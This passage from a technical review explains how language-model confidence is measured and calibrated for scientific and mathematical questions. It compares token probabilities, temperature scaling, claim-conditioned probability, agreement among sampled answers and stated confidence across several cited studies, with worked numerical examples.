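The result for Magistral is harder to interpret because its concentrated probabilities may partly reflect a forced ending to its reasoning. The model almost never finished reasoning on its own, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence saying that it should now respond with a single letter. The other reasoning models could write up to 10,240 tokens.

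### Whether reasoning caused the higher error

The rise in ECE from MMLU to GPQA does not prove that token probabilities contain less information about reasoning questions. Müller and colleagues themselves warn that when nearly all scores are close to 1, ECE mostly measures accuracy. If a model gives every answer a score of 0.99, its ECE is 0.09 on a set where it gets 90% right and 0.54 on a set where it gets 45% right. On both sets, the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same. GPQA is harder than MMLU for most models, so scores close to 1 would produce a higher ECE on it even if the need for reasoning had no separate effect.

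Having to answer immediately made the problems harder. Many models solve GSM8K problems easily when they can write out the steps, but the base and instruction-tuned models had to choose a letter without doing so. The experiment therefore tested their confidence in a quick guess at a multi-step problem. A chemist might instead ask for a worked solution, and only the results from the reasoning models provide evidence about that use.

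The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models also has weaknesses. It is observational, since the researchers compared finished models rather than training their own. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, and some pairs differ in more than instruction tuning. For example, the study includes the base version of Llama 3.1 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3.

The prompt also suited some models better than others. On average, instruction-tuned models put 99% of their probability on the four letters, and base models only 24%. A plainer prompt raised the average for base models to 59% but lowered it for instruction-tuned models to 36%. Scaling the letter probabilities to add up to 1 greatly improved calibration in the base model that Müller and colleagues show as an example, but the base models' scores are still based on a small part of their total probability.

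*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) partly confirms the effect of instruction tuning. It compared several uncertainty measures in small and mostly older models. On one question set, option-letter probability was well calibrated for most models, but in every instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral model, higher confidence tended to go with lower accuracy. Many other measures also got worse after instruction tuning, though some measures seemed to improve on questions without a fixed list of options. The damage may therefore be greatest in the multiple-choice format that Müller and colleagues used.

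*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) starts from one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and varies only the training. Three further versions were trained on the same collection of mathematics problems: one to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model, one by reinforcement learning, and one to match the stronger model's token probabilities on text that the small model had generated. This makes differences in calibration among the three much easier to attribute to the training method.

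Because all the versions start from an instruction-tuned model, the design can isolate the effects of reasoning training but not those of instruction tuning. It also uses only mathematics questions. The starting model was already poor at estimating a problem's difficulty before reasoning about it. Its AUROC averaged 0.59 over four sets, and on one of them it was 0.42, worse than guessing.

### When rescaling can help

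Temperature scaling is one remedy for scores that are too high. On a four-option question where the other three options share the remaining probability equally, dividing the raw outputs by a temperature of 2.5 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.76 and a score of 0.999 to 0.89.

Kadavath and colleagues used this temperature on their models trained with human feedback. The single value largely fixed calibration on three sets of questions, which suggests that one correction can sometimes work across sets. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the scores in ways that no temperature could correct.

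Müller and colleagues argue that this has now happened. In polarised models, the leading option's raw output is so far above the others that, in their view, the remaining differences are mostly noise. They did not test this by trying a range of temperatures, so it remains an argument.

Whether rescaling can work depends on the small differences that remain among high scores. Take two sets of 100 answers, each with 50 right and 50 wrong:

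| How the scores fall | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at 0.999, wrong answers at 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Half of each group at 0.999, half at 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

Both sets look the same on a reliability diagram, with a single point near confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.5. In the upper row, the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, so a correction fitted to answers marked right or wrong could turn 0.999 into a score near 1 and 0.99 into a score near 0. In the lower row, the scores are unrelated to which answers are right. The best possible correction gives every answer 0.5, which reduces ECE to 0 but leaves AUROC unchanged.

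A polarised model can therefore have a high ECE even when its scores still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Anyone who wants to use the scores on chemistry questions should first check their AUROC on marked chemistry answers, with the scores recorded to enough decimal places to preserve small differences. If AUROC is close to 0.5, no rescaling will make the scores useful for finding errors.

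Adjusting the temperature before computing confidence scores can change their ranking as well as their level, because it can alter the relative weight of different answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* argues for fitting one temperature to the token probabilities before combining them into a confidence score for each meaning. The paper concerns general question answering, so the method's value for long derivations needs a separate test.

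### Long answers and vanishing products

A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, the option letter, but a worked solution may contain thousands. The simplest score for a long text is the product of its token probabilities. This score is lower whenever the model could have phrased something differently, even if the meaning would have been the same.

Claim-conditioned probability is a way to ignore differences in wording. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, where they used it to check individual claims in generated biographies. For each token in a text, the method takes the most likely alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. A separate language model, trained to recognise whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, sorts the alternatives into those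 that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The confidence for the token is

$$\frac{\text{probability of tokens that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of tokens that keep or contradict it}}$$

Suppose a model writes "The reaction releases heat". For the verb, it assigned a probability of 0.5 to "releases", 0.2 to "liberates", 0.1 to "absorbs", and the remaining 0.2 to words that neither keep nor contradict the meaning. The plain token probability is 0.5. The claim-conditioned probability is (0.5 + 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.88, because the calculation counts "liberates" as support for the claim and leaves out the words that neither keep nor contradict its meaning. To score a whole claim, the method multiplies the claim-conditioned probabilities of the claim's tokens.

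Multiplication is reasonable for a claim of ten words but fails for a long solution. If every token has a confidence of 0.99, the product after 1,000 tokens is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

A 1,000-token answer would need a typical token confidence of 0.9996 to score 0.7. When Müller and colleagues applied the method to whole responses in their second experiment, the scores fell towards 0 and had no meaningful relation to correctness.

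Multiplying token probabilities makes length dominate the ranking of answers. This is a more serious problem than the small size of the scores, which a correction could spread over the whole scale. At 0.99 per token, a 500-token answer has a score of 0.007, more than 150 times that of a 1,000-token answer, although nothing suggests that the shorter one is more likely to be right. The product also includes the probabilities of words such as "the" and "of", which carry no information about the physics. If the model that compares meanings misclassifies a synonym as a contradiction, that one error lowers the score of the whole answer.

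Averaging removes the effect of length but hides single mistakes. The usual average is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ token scores. In a 1,000-token solution with every token at 0.99, the mean is 0.99. If one decisive token, such as the choice between a whole sphere and a half sphere, falls to 0.10, the mean drops only to 0.988. A reader could easily miss that difference, even though the rest of the solution may depend on that token. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* addresses this kind of problem with six types of generated task, each with one exact long answer, so researchers can check whether a low score falls on the part of an answer that is wrong.

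P(True) avoids multiplying token probabilities, because the model reads the whole solution and gives one judgement. But on the science and mathematics sets in the second experiment by Müller and colleagues, several models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1, and the scores did not track correctness. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model has already committed to a line of reasoning before it judges the result. The reasoning that led to a wrong capacitance is then in the prompt, where it supports that answer. This result is much less favourable than the one from 2022, but the models, question sets and prompts all differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scientific reasoning.

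*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 21 uncertainty methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, with and without written reasoning. How well a method worked again depended on the type of task, and also on whether the model reasoned first. Two methods that compare repeated answers did best overall. Larger models gave lower uncertainty estimates, which could be a sign of overconfidence, but larger models usually make fewer mistakes, so some of the extra confidence may be justified.

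## Confidence from agreement among sampled answers

Language models usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Agreement methods treat this variation as a sign of uncertainty. They compare only the final answers, so they avoid multiplying thousands of token probabilities, which gives a number close to zero.

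An evaluator asks the model the same question $N$ times, extracts the final answer from each response, and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. The largest group supplies the answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence score. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ samples,

$$c = \max_k \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Suppose a chemist asks a model ten times how many grams of tungsten 10 g of tungsten trioxide contains. Seven responses give 7.93 g, with wording that varies from "7.93 grams" to "about 7.93 g of W". Two give 8.52 g, which would be right for tungsten dioxide, and one gives 9.20 g, calculated from a formula with only one oxygen atom. The method returns 7.93 g with a confidence of 0.7.

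Semantic entropy uses the same groups but takes account of how the minority answers divide. With $p_k = n_k/N$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when all $N$ samples agree and $\ln N$ when they all differ. In the tungsten example it is 0.80. If all three wrong answers had been 8.52 g, the confidence would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because the answers would be less spread out.

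An evaluator can compute AUROC for entropy by treating low values as high confidence. ECE, however, requires a score that can be read as a probability, and an entropy of 0.80 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### Early tests on biographies and short answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the idea to biographies. A model writes several biographies of the same person, and the method checks each sentence of the first against the others. The samples should repeat facts the model has learned but contradict one another where it makes details up, as DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday did.

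In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) gave the name "consistency hypothesis" to the assumption that agreement among a model's responses can be used as a measure of confidence in them.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known in 2024 with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. In tests that included trivia, biomedical questions, arithmetic word problems and biographies, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than P(True) did.

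Most of those questions test recall, including many of the biomedical ones. Müller and colleagues left semantic entropy out of their experiments partly because they thought earlier tests covered only short factual questions and did not assess calibration. They overlooked the arithmetic problems in those tests, but these take far fewer steps than a university physics problem. Their criticism about calibration matters more, because ranking trivia answers well does not show that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

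### Why agreement can be calibrated in a base model

Base models tend to give an answer as often as that answer is right, even though pretraining does not explicitly reward them for this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model would predict text better if it lowered the probability of every wording of that answer and raised all the others in proportion. Its average penalty for the choice of answer would fall from

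$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

to

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theory only partly supports this assumption, so the full explanation is still a conjecture.

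The adjustment is easier to learn if a model can predict which answers its opening words will lead to. A model asked for the capital of France could begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". To make Paris a less likely answer overall, it has to change the probabilities of these openings, which requires estimating how often each one leads to Paris. The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the right one.

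A model can probably make this prediction for the capital of France, but usually not for the capacitor problem, because it has to work through the steps to arrive at a formula. Chain-of-thought is useful because it leads to answers the model could not have given immediately, but this also means that the condition the theory depends on no longer holds.

The theory also covers only training with the $-\ln p$ penalty. It neither predicts nor rules out calibration after training that rewards right answers or preferred responses.

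### Tests on trivia and mathematics

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their question sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, test recall. The other two are GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which has mostly competition-level ones.

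They sampled 50 responses to each question. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on mathematics only, chain-of-thought. On the recall sets, a separate language model grouped equivalent answers, so that "Seattle, WA" counted as "Seattle". On mathematics, they grouped answers by comparing the final numbers or expressions. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on sharp boundaries between bins.

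Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on mathematics as well as trivia. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. By contrast, in the earlier results on option letters, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated.

Chain-of-thought made the calibration of base models much worse on both mathematics sets. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.02–0.03 when they answered directly and 0.20–0.23 when they reasoned first. The models and problems were the same in both conditions, so a change of topic cannot explain the difference.

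The reasoning base models were underconfident. Suppose 20 of 50 samples reach the right answer to a problem and no wrong answer appears more than twice. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.4. If the most common answer had that confidence on each of 100 problems and was right on 95 of them, accuracy would exceed confidence by 0.55.

Long derivations can easily produce this pattern. At 91% accuracy per step, only 39% of ten-step attempts succeed. The correct attempts all end at the same number, while the others can go wrong at any step and in many ways, so they rarely agree. Taking more samples would make the vote more reliable, but the most common answer's share would stay near 39%.

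The same score can therefore mean different things on different questions. When a base model answers trivia directly, 40% agreement means roughly a 40% chance of being right, but when the same model reasons through school mathematics, it can mean the answer is almost certainly right. A correction fitted to one kind of question would make the scores worse on the other.

Instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, were often miscalibrated in all three styles of answer, and usually overconfident. Agreement among their sampled answers was not reliably calibrated even on the two recall sets, where Nakkiran and colleagues found no settings in which models were mostly underconfident. With chain-of-thought, the instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

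A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that preference training is the part of later training that harms calibration. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second had also learned to imitate written responses, using the same penalty as pretraining. The third had received this training and then direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

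Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. To measure how well a model can anticipate its own answers, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the spread of answers the model would give in each style. Calibration was good where the predictions were accurate. The poor predictions came from chain-of-thought and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences, and calibration was poor in these cases too. Because most of the poor predictions involved chain-of-thought, the test cannot rule out some other effect of reasoning on calibration.

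### Tests on science questions

Neither mathematics set requires a model to choose a physical law or convert units. The broadest evidence on science comes from Müller and colleagues' second experiment, which compared four methods on 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

Müller and colleagues took 250 questions each from MMLU, SciQ, both parts of ARC, GPQA, SciBench, GSM8K and SVAMP (a set of arithmetic word problems that contain distracting information), and sampled ten responses to every prompt. They scored the same responses for agreement, stated confidence, P(True) and claim-conditioned probability, so differences among the four methods cannot come from differences in the responses.

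Of the four methods, only agreement among sampled answers was consistently related to correctness. The more samples shared an answer, the more often it was right, on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, including on GPQA and SciBench. Answers also varied more on these two harder sets, as expected if variation is a sign of doubt. Müller and colleagues concluded that agreement gave the most reliable calibration.

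In this experiment, the researchers showed the model one multiple-choice option at a time to avoid biases towards particular letters or positions. The model reasoned about the option and then judged it correct or incorrect. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of the four options and measured agreement on each option as the share of its ten responses that reached the same verdict.

Judging each option is different from solving a GPQA problem and comparing final answers. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would give the same verdict every time and be right on 75% of verdicts. The format also uses many tokens, about 96,000 for the 40 responses to one GPQA question at the average response length.

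SciBench is closer to what a chemist needs because the model has to calculate a numerical answer. Ten responses to one SciBench problem totaled about 23,000 tokens on average, while ten answers to a trivia question might need fewer than a hundred.

### What the correlation measures

For the main comparison of the four methods, Müller and colleagues sorted each model's responses to each question set into bins by confidence, then calculated the correlation between the bins' confidence and accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rises linearly with confidence, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

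This measure can give a perfect score even when calibration is poor, because it doesn't measure how far accuracy is from confidence. The table shows three invented methods, each with the same number of answers in all five bins.

| | Accuracy at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1.0 | Correlation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
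| Underconfident | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The correlation also weights every non-empty bin equally, so a bin with five responses counts as much as one with 5,000. It may therefore be a poor guide to the scores that most answers receive.

The results on the multiple-choice sets have a further problem, because Müller and colleagues scored every response, not only those giving the most common verdict. If the model accepts an option in seven responses and rejects it in three, the seven each get a confidence score of 0.7 and the three each get 0.3, and exactly one of the two verdicts is correct.

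Suppose the majority verdict is right 75% of the time, whether the vote is 6–4, 10–0 or anything in between. Majority responses are then right 75% of the time at every score from 0.6 to 1.0, and minority responses are right 25% of the time at every score from 0.1 to 0.4. Responses in a tie score 0.5 and are right half the time. The correlation between score and accuracy over these ten bins is about 0.90, even though the size of the majority doesn't help decide which majority verdicts to trust.

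This calculation shows that a high correlation on GPQA is weaker evidence than it appears, not that agreement failed there. The SciBench result is more informative because the answers are numbers, so their scores do not come in mirror-image pairs. Even on SciBench, though, minority answers receive low scores and are usually wrong, which raises the correlation.

### Whether the two studies conflict

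Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement is often poorly calibrated after chain-of-thought, while Müller and colleagues found it reliable in models that reasoned before answering. Differences in models and questions explain some of this disagreement, since only Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and only Müller and colleagues used science datasets. But both studies included GSM8K and tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 8B.

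Most of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. Take a model that solves every problem in four of ten attempts and gives six different wrong answers in the others. The four correct responses each score 0.4, and the six wrong ones each score 0.1, because a response counts as agreeing with itself. Accuracy is 100% at 0.4 and 0% at 0.1, so the scores rank the responses perfectly and the correlation is 1. But ECE is

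$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

This model would count as a success for agreement on the measure Müller and colleagues used, but as severely underconfident on the one Nakkiran and colleagues used.

Some disagreement remains, because Müller and colleagues also describe the confidence scores in their reliability diagrams as well aligned with accuracy. They plot each method's ECE for every pair of model and question set but do not print the values for agreement. To settle this, someone would need to compute ECE for the most common answer only, using the same GSM8K responses for both analyses.

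For now, the evidence that agreement can rank answers by how likely they are to be right is stronger than the evidence that it is calibrated. A chemist who has time to check only a few worked solutions has good reason to start with those whose sampled answers agree least, but much less reason to read 70% agreement on an equilibrium calculation as a 70% chance of being right.

### The number of samples and the temperature

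Using the same few samples to choose an answer and to score it tends to make the score too high. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, its true agreement is 50%. But ten samples will usually split unevenly, and the more common answer will make up 62% of them on average. With 50 samples, the average is 56%.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose choosing the answer from one set of samples and measuring its share in another. When a model splits evenly between two answers, this score averages 0.5, the correct value. When the split is uneven, the score can be too low, because the answer chosen from the first set is sometimes the less common one. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the ordinary score averages 0.65 and the new one 0.55, with ten samples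 in each set and ties broken at random.

Wang and colleagues prove that separating the samples lowers calibration error on hard questions, where the leading answers are close. On easy questions, the scores with and without separation are nearly the same, so a large gap between them is a sign that a question is hard for the model.

One study tested five commercial models on three open-ended question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam. Scores based on agreement among separately sampled answers had lower calibration error than stated confidence for the large majority of models and question sets. This extends the evidence to expert questions and to models whose token probabilities are not public. But stated confidence is often too high, so doing better than it does not show that agreement was well calibrated in absolute terms.

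Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose the first token determines the answer, and the two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the leading answer makes up about 60% of a large sample. At 0.5 it makes up about 69%, and at 2 about 55%. The confidence score therefore changes with temperature even though the model and the accuracy of its leading answer stay the same.

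*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* reports that the usual fixed temperatures produce scores that are systematically miscalibrated and discriminate poorly. Müller and colleagues did not try several temperatures, arguing that temperature mainly changes how varied the responses are. That argument is reasonable for stated confidence, but agreement directly measures how varied the responses are, so their agreement results might differ at another temperature.

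### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement cannot reveal an error that every sample shares, and Wang and colleagues point out that a model's answers can all agree and all be wrong. If all ten solutions to the capacitor problem split the charge evenly and reached the same wrong formula, the confidence would be 1 and the entropy 0.

More sampling does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives the same answer. Suppose a chemist has 100 answers, the samples all agree on 60 of them, and 12 of those 60 are wrong. If the chemist checks the answers in order of increasing agreement, the first 40 checks will miss all 12 errors. The scores cannot guide the remaining checks, because all 60 answers have a confidence of 1.

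Shared errors also occur on recall questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have learned the same false answer from many texts. On reasoning questions, the textbook substitutions that Liu and colleagues observed could plausibly recur in every attempt, while an arithmetic slip is more likely to vary between attempts.

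A model's training probably affects how often its sampled answers share an error. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 even after chain-of-thought: their most common answers were wrong more often than the level of agreement implied. The base models, whose wrong answers scattered, were underconfident on the same questions. Training that concentrates a model's responses can therefore raise agreement more than it raises accuracy.

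The results on GPQA and SciBench suggest that shared errors are not common enough to make agreement useless for ranking answers. But a user who plans to accept unanimous answers without checking them needs to know how often such answers are wrong on similar questions. The highest-confidence point on a reliability diagram shows this directly, whereas a correlation over all the bins can hide it.

A second signal could help if it is lower when the sampled answers agree on a wrong answer. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on four question-answering tasks with one open model. The best overall was CoCoA, which combines the model's token probabilities with the consistency of its responses and improved both calibration and discrimination. However, in many instruction-tuned models the token probabilities are close to 1 for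 nearly every answer, so CoCoA may miss errors that the sampled answers share.

### Answers that are hard to group

All these scores depend on deciding which answers mean the same thing. If ten samples are all correct but the grouping method puts six in one group and four in another, the confidence drops from 1 to 0.6. If it merges a wrong answer with the correct ones, the confidence is too high.

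Agreement between numerical answers to scientific questions is hard to judge because the answers involve rounding and units. Müller and colleagues required exact equality for the simple arithmetic sets, where most answers are whole numbers. That rule would count 7.93 g and 7.932 g as different answers, so for SciBench they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to group the answers.

A fixed tolerance does not fully solve the problem either. With a tolerance of 1%, 7.86 matches 7.93 and 7.93 matches 8.00, but 7.86 does not match 8.00, so the size of the largest group depends on which answer the evaluator starts from.

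Formulas can look different and still be equal. The capacitance from the earlier example is $2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,ab/(b-a)$. A model could also write it as

$$\frac{4\pi\bar{\varepsilon}}{1/a - 1/b}, \qquad \bar{\varepsilon} = \frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2}$$

A program that compares text would treat two equivalent algebraic expressions as different answers. A language model might correctly classify them as the same, but it could also make an algebraic mistake, which would affect the confidence score.

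To check one part of their procedure, Müller and colleagues had three language models judge whether each of 10,000 responses to MMLU questions was correct. All three agreed on 97.7% of the responses. This agreement supports the marking of multiple-choice responses, which each end in a simple verdict. It provides less evidence about how well the procedure handles the harder task of deciding whether two SciBench answers are equivalent.

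Some questions have several right answers. Asked to name a noble gas, a model might answer helium, neon, argon and krypton equally often. Each answer would then make up only 25% of the samples, although all four are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) introduces a test set for this problem, with 12,000 question–answer pairs from six factual domains and up to six correct answers per question. It notes that agreement methods may give low confidence when valid answers differ. Many open questions in chemistry also have several right answers, such as requests for a suitable solvent or a workable route to a compound.

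Explanations are even harder to group. If a chemist asks why a reaction slows down when the solvent changes, two responses may give the same main cause but differ on the mechanism, or agree on four points and contradict each other on a fifth. A method that sorts answers into groups has to treat the two as the same despite the contradiction, or as different despite what they share. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may not be usable for such open-ended answers. In their trials, splitting long scientific answers into separate claims often produced tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims, each of which needed its own check.

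## Confidence that models state in words or numbers

Müller and colleagues used about 96,000 tokens to measure agreement on a single GPQA question. Asking a model how sure it is adds only a few tokens to its answer and works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not public.

Stated confidence can also apply to what an answer means, whereas token probabilities depend on its wording. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word is likely to follow the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the sentence is false. A model asked how likely the claim is to be true could still reply "2%".

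### Ways of asking

In the simplest prompt, researchers ask a model for an answer and a confidence percentage together. Zeng and colleagues, for example, told models to reason step by step and then give a final answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

In a second-turn prompt, the model answers first, and the evaluator then asks how likely that answer is to be correct. This resembles P(True), except that the model writes its confidence as a number, so the evaluator doesn't need token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues asked the follow-up question in a separate chat because people often find others' mistakes more easily than their own.

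A top-K prompt asks for several guesses with a probability for each. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). For example, a model asked how much tungsten 10 g of tungsten trioxide contains might answer 7.93 g (70%), 8.52 g (20%) and 9.20 g (5%). Listing alternatives may make the model less likely to give its first answer a probability of 95%.

For multi-step problems, Xiong and colleagues also asked models for their confidence at each step and multiplied the results. Like the formula $p^t$, this assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

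Some studies ask models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 instead of giving a percentage, as Mirza and colleagues did for ChemBench. An evaluator can use these ratings to rank answers but cannot compute ECE from them, because a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### Early results

In 2023 Xiong and colleagues tested five models on eight question sets, which covered arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and business ethics, but no trivia or natural science. Most of the stated confidence scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people write about confidence.

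With the simplest prompt, average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4's AUROC averaged only 0.63. Better prompts improved ECE more than AUROC. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of GSM8K problems correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but the scores could not be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones because they were all identical.

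Sampling did much better than stated confidence on arithmetic. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.55 for stated confidence. On professional law questions, which depend more on specialist knowledge, the AUROCs were 0.66 and 0.52.

Tian and colleagues were more optimistic. According to Zeng and colleagues, the Tian study showed that stated confidence can be well calibrated in models trained with human feedback. Both early studies found that results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

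### Matched models on recall and science

Zeng and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons between recall and science. They tested models with 14 billion parameters, models with 32 billion, and DeepSeek's much larger V3 and R1. At each of the two smaller sizes, they tested an instruction-tuned model, a distilled model (trained to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger model), and a distilled model further trained with reinforcement learning.

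The recall sets were SimpleQA and FreshQA. The science sets were the 198 questions in GPQA's hard "diamond" subset and 1,500 questions from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. Each model also made five attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The table gives ECE for the confidence that models stated as a percentage with their answers.

| Model | Training | AIME | GPQA | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
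|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.514 | 0.625 | 0.436 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 0.342 | 0.244 | 0.386 | 0.719 | 0.523 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.378 | 0.705 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.446 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.352 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
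| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.298 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.427 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.160 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

All five reasoning models were worse calibrated on recall, with a higher ECE on both recall sets than on GPQA. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model had about half the ECE of its instruction-tuned counterpart on GPQA, but a higher ECE on SimpleQA. Choosing between these two models by their ECE on SimpleQA would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse calibrated on GPQA.

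Much of the improvement on GPQA came from more accurate answers. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, accuracy rose from 36% for the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model to 54% for the distilled model, while average confidence fell only from 83% to 78%. Between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, accuracy rose by 20 points and confidence fell by about 7.

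Discrimination improved on GPQA too. AUROC rose from 0.64 for the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model to 0.74 for the distilled one, and from 0.72 for V3 to 0.79 for R1. Within each pair, it differed by only about 0.01 on SimpleQA. It also differed little on SuperGPQA, where even R1 reached only 0.66. Zeng and colleagues class SuperGPQA as scientific reasoning, but it covers many disciplines, so more of its questions may depend on specialist facts.

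Reinforcement learning lowered ECE further on every set in the table, although DeepCoder was trained this way on computer code and Skywork on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it improves calibration across subjects. The GPQA evidence for this is weak in the smaller pair of models, where ECE fell by 0.019 and accuracy rose by 0.021, or about four questions. The evidence is stronger in the larger pair, where ECE fell by 0.043 and accuracy rose by only 0.010.

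The distilled and instruction-tuned models both started from base models, so the table compares two kinds of further training. It does not show how distillation would change an instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek-R1 is also not a direct continuation of V3.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

The reasoning models declined to answer much less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Across both recall sets combined, the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model declined 1,136 times and the distilled one 102 times. For the 32-billion-parameter pair, the counts were 2,492 and 76. DeepSeek-V3 declined 480 times and R1 81 times.

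Most of the extra answers were wrong. The smaller distilled model was right on 2.4% of the questions that it attempted and its instruction-tuned counterpart declined. Its ECE on these questions was 0.718, which implies an average confidence of about 74%. R1 was right on 11.4% of the questions that only it attempted.

ECE on the recall sets is calculated only from attempted questions, so a model could have a higher ECE simply because it attempts more hard questions. Zeng and colleagues checked this by comparing models on questions that both had attempted. The smaller distilled model still had a higher ECE than its instruction-tuned counterpart (0.692 against 0.598), so the extra attempts do not explain the whole difference. R1 still had a lower ECE than V3 on shared questions (0.317 against 0.496). Zeng and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about weaker awareness of missing knowledge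 to small models.

### Longer reasoning

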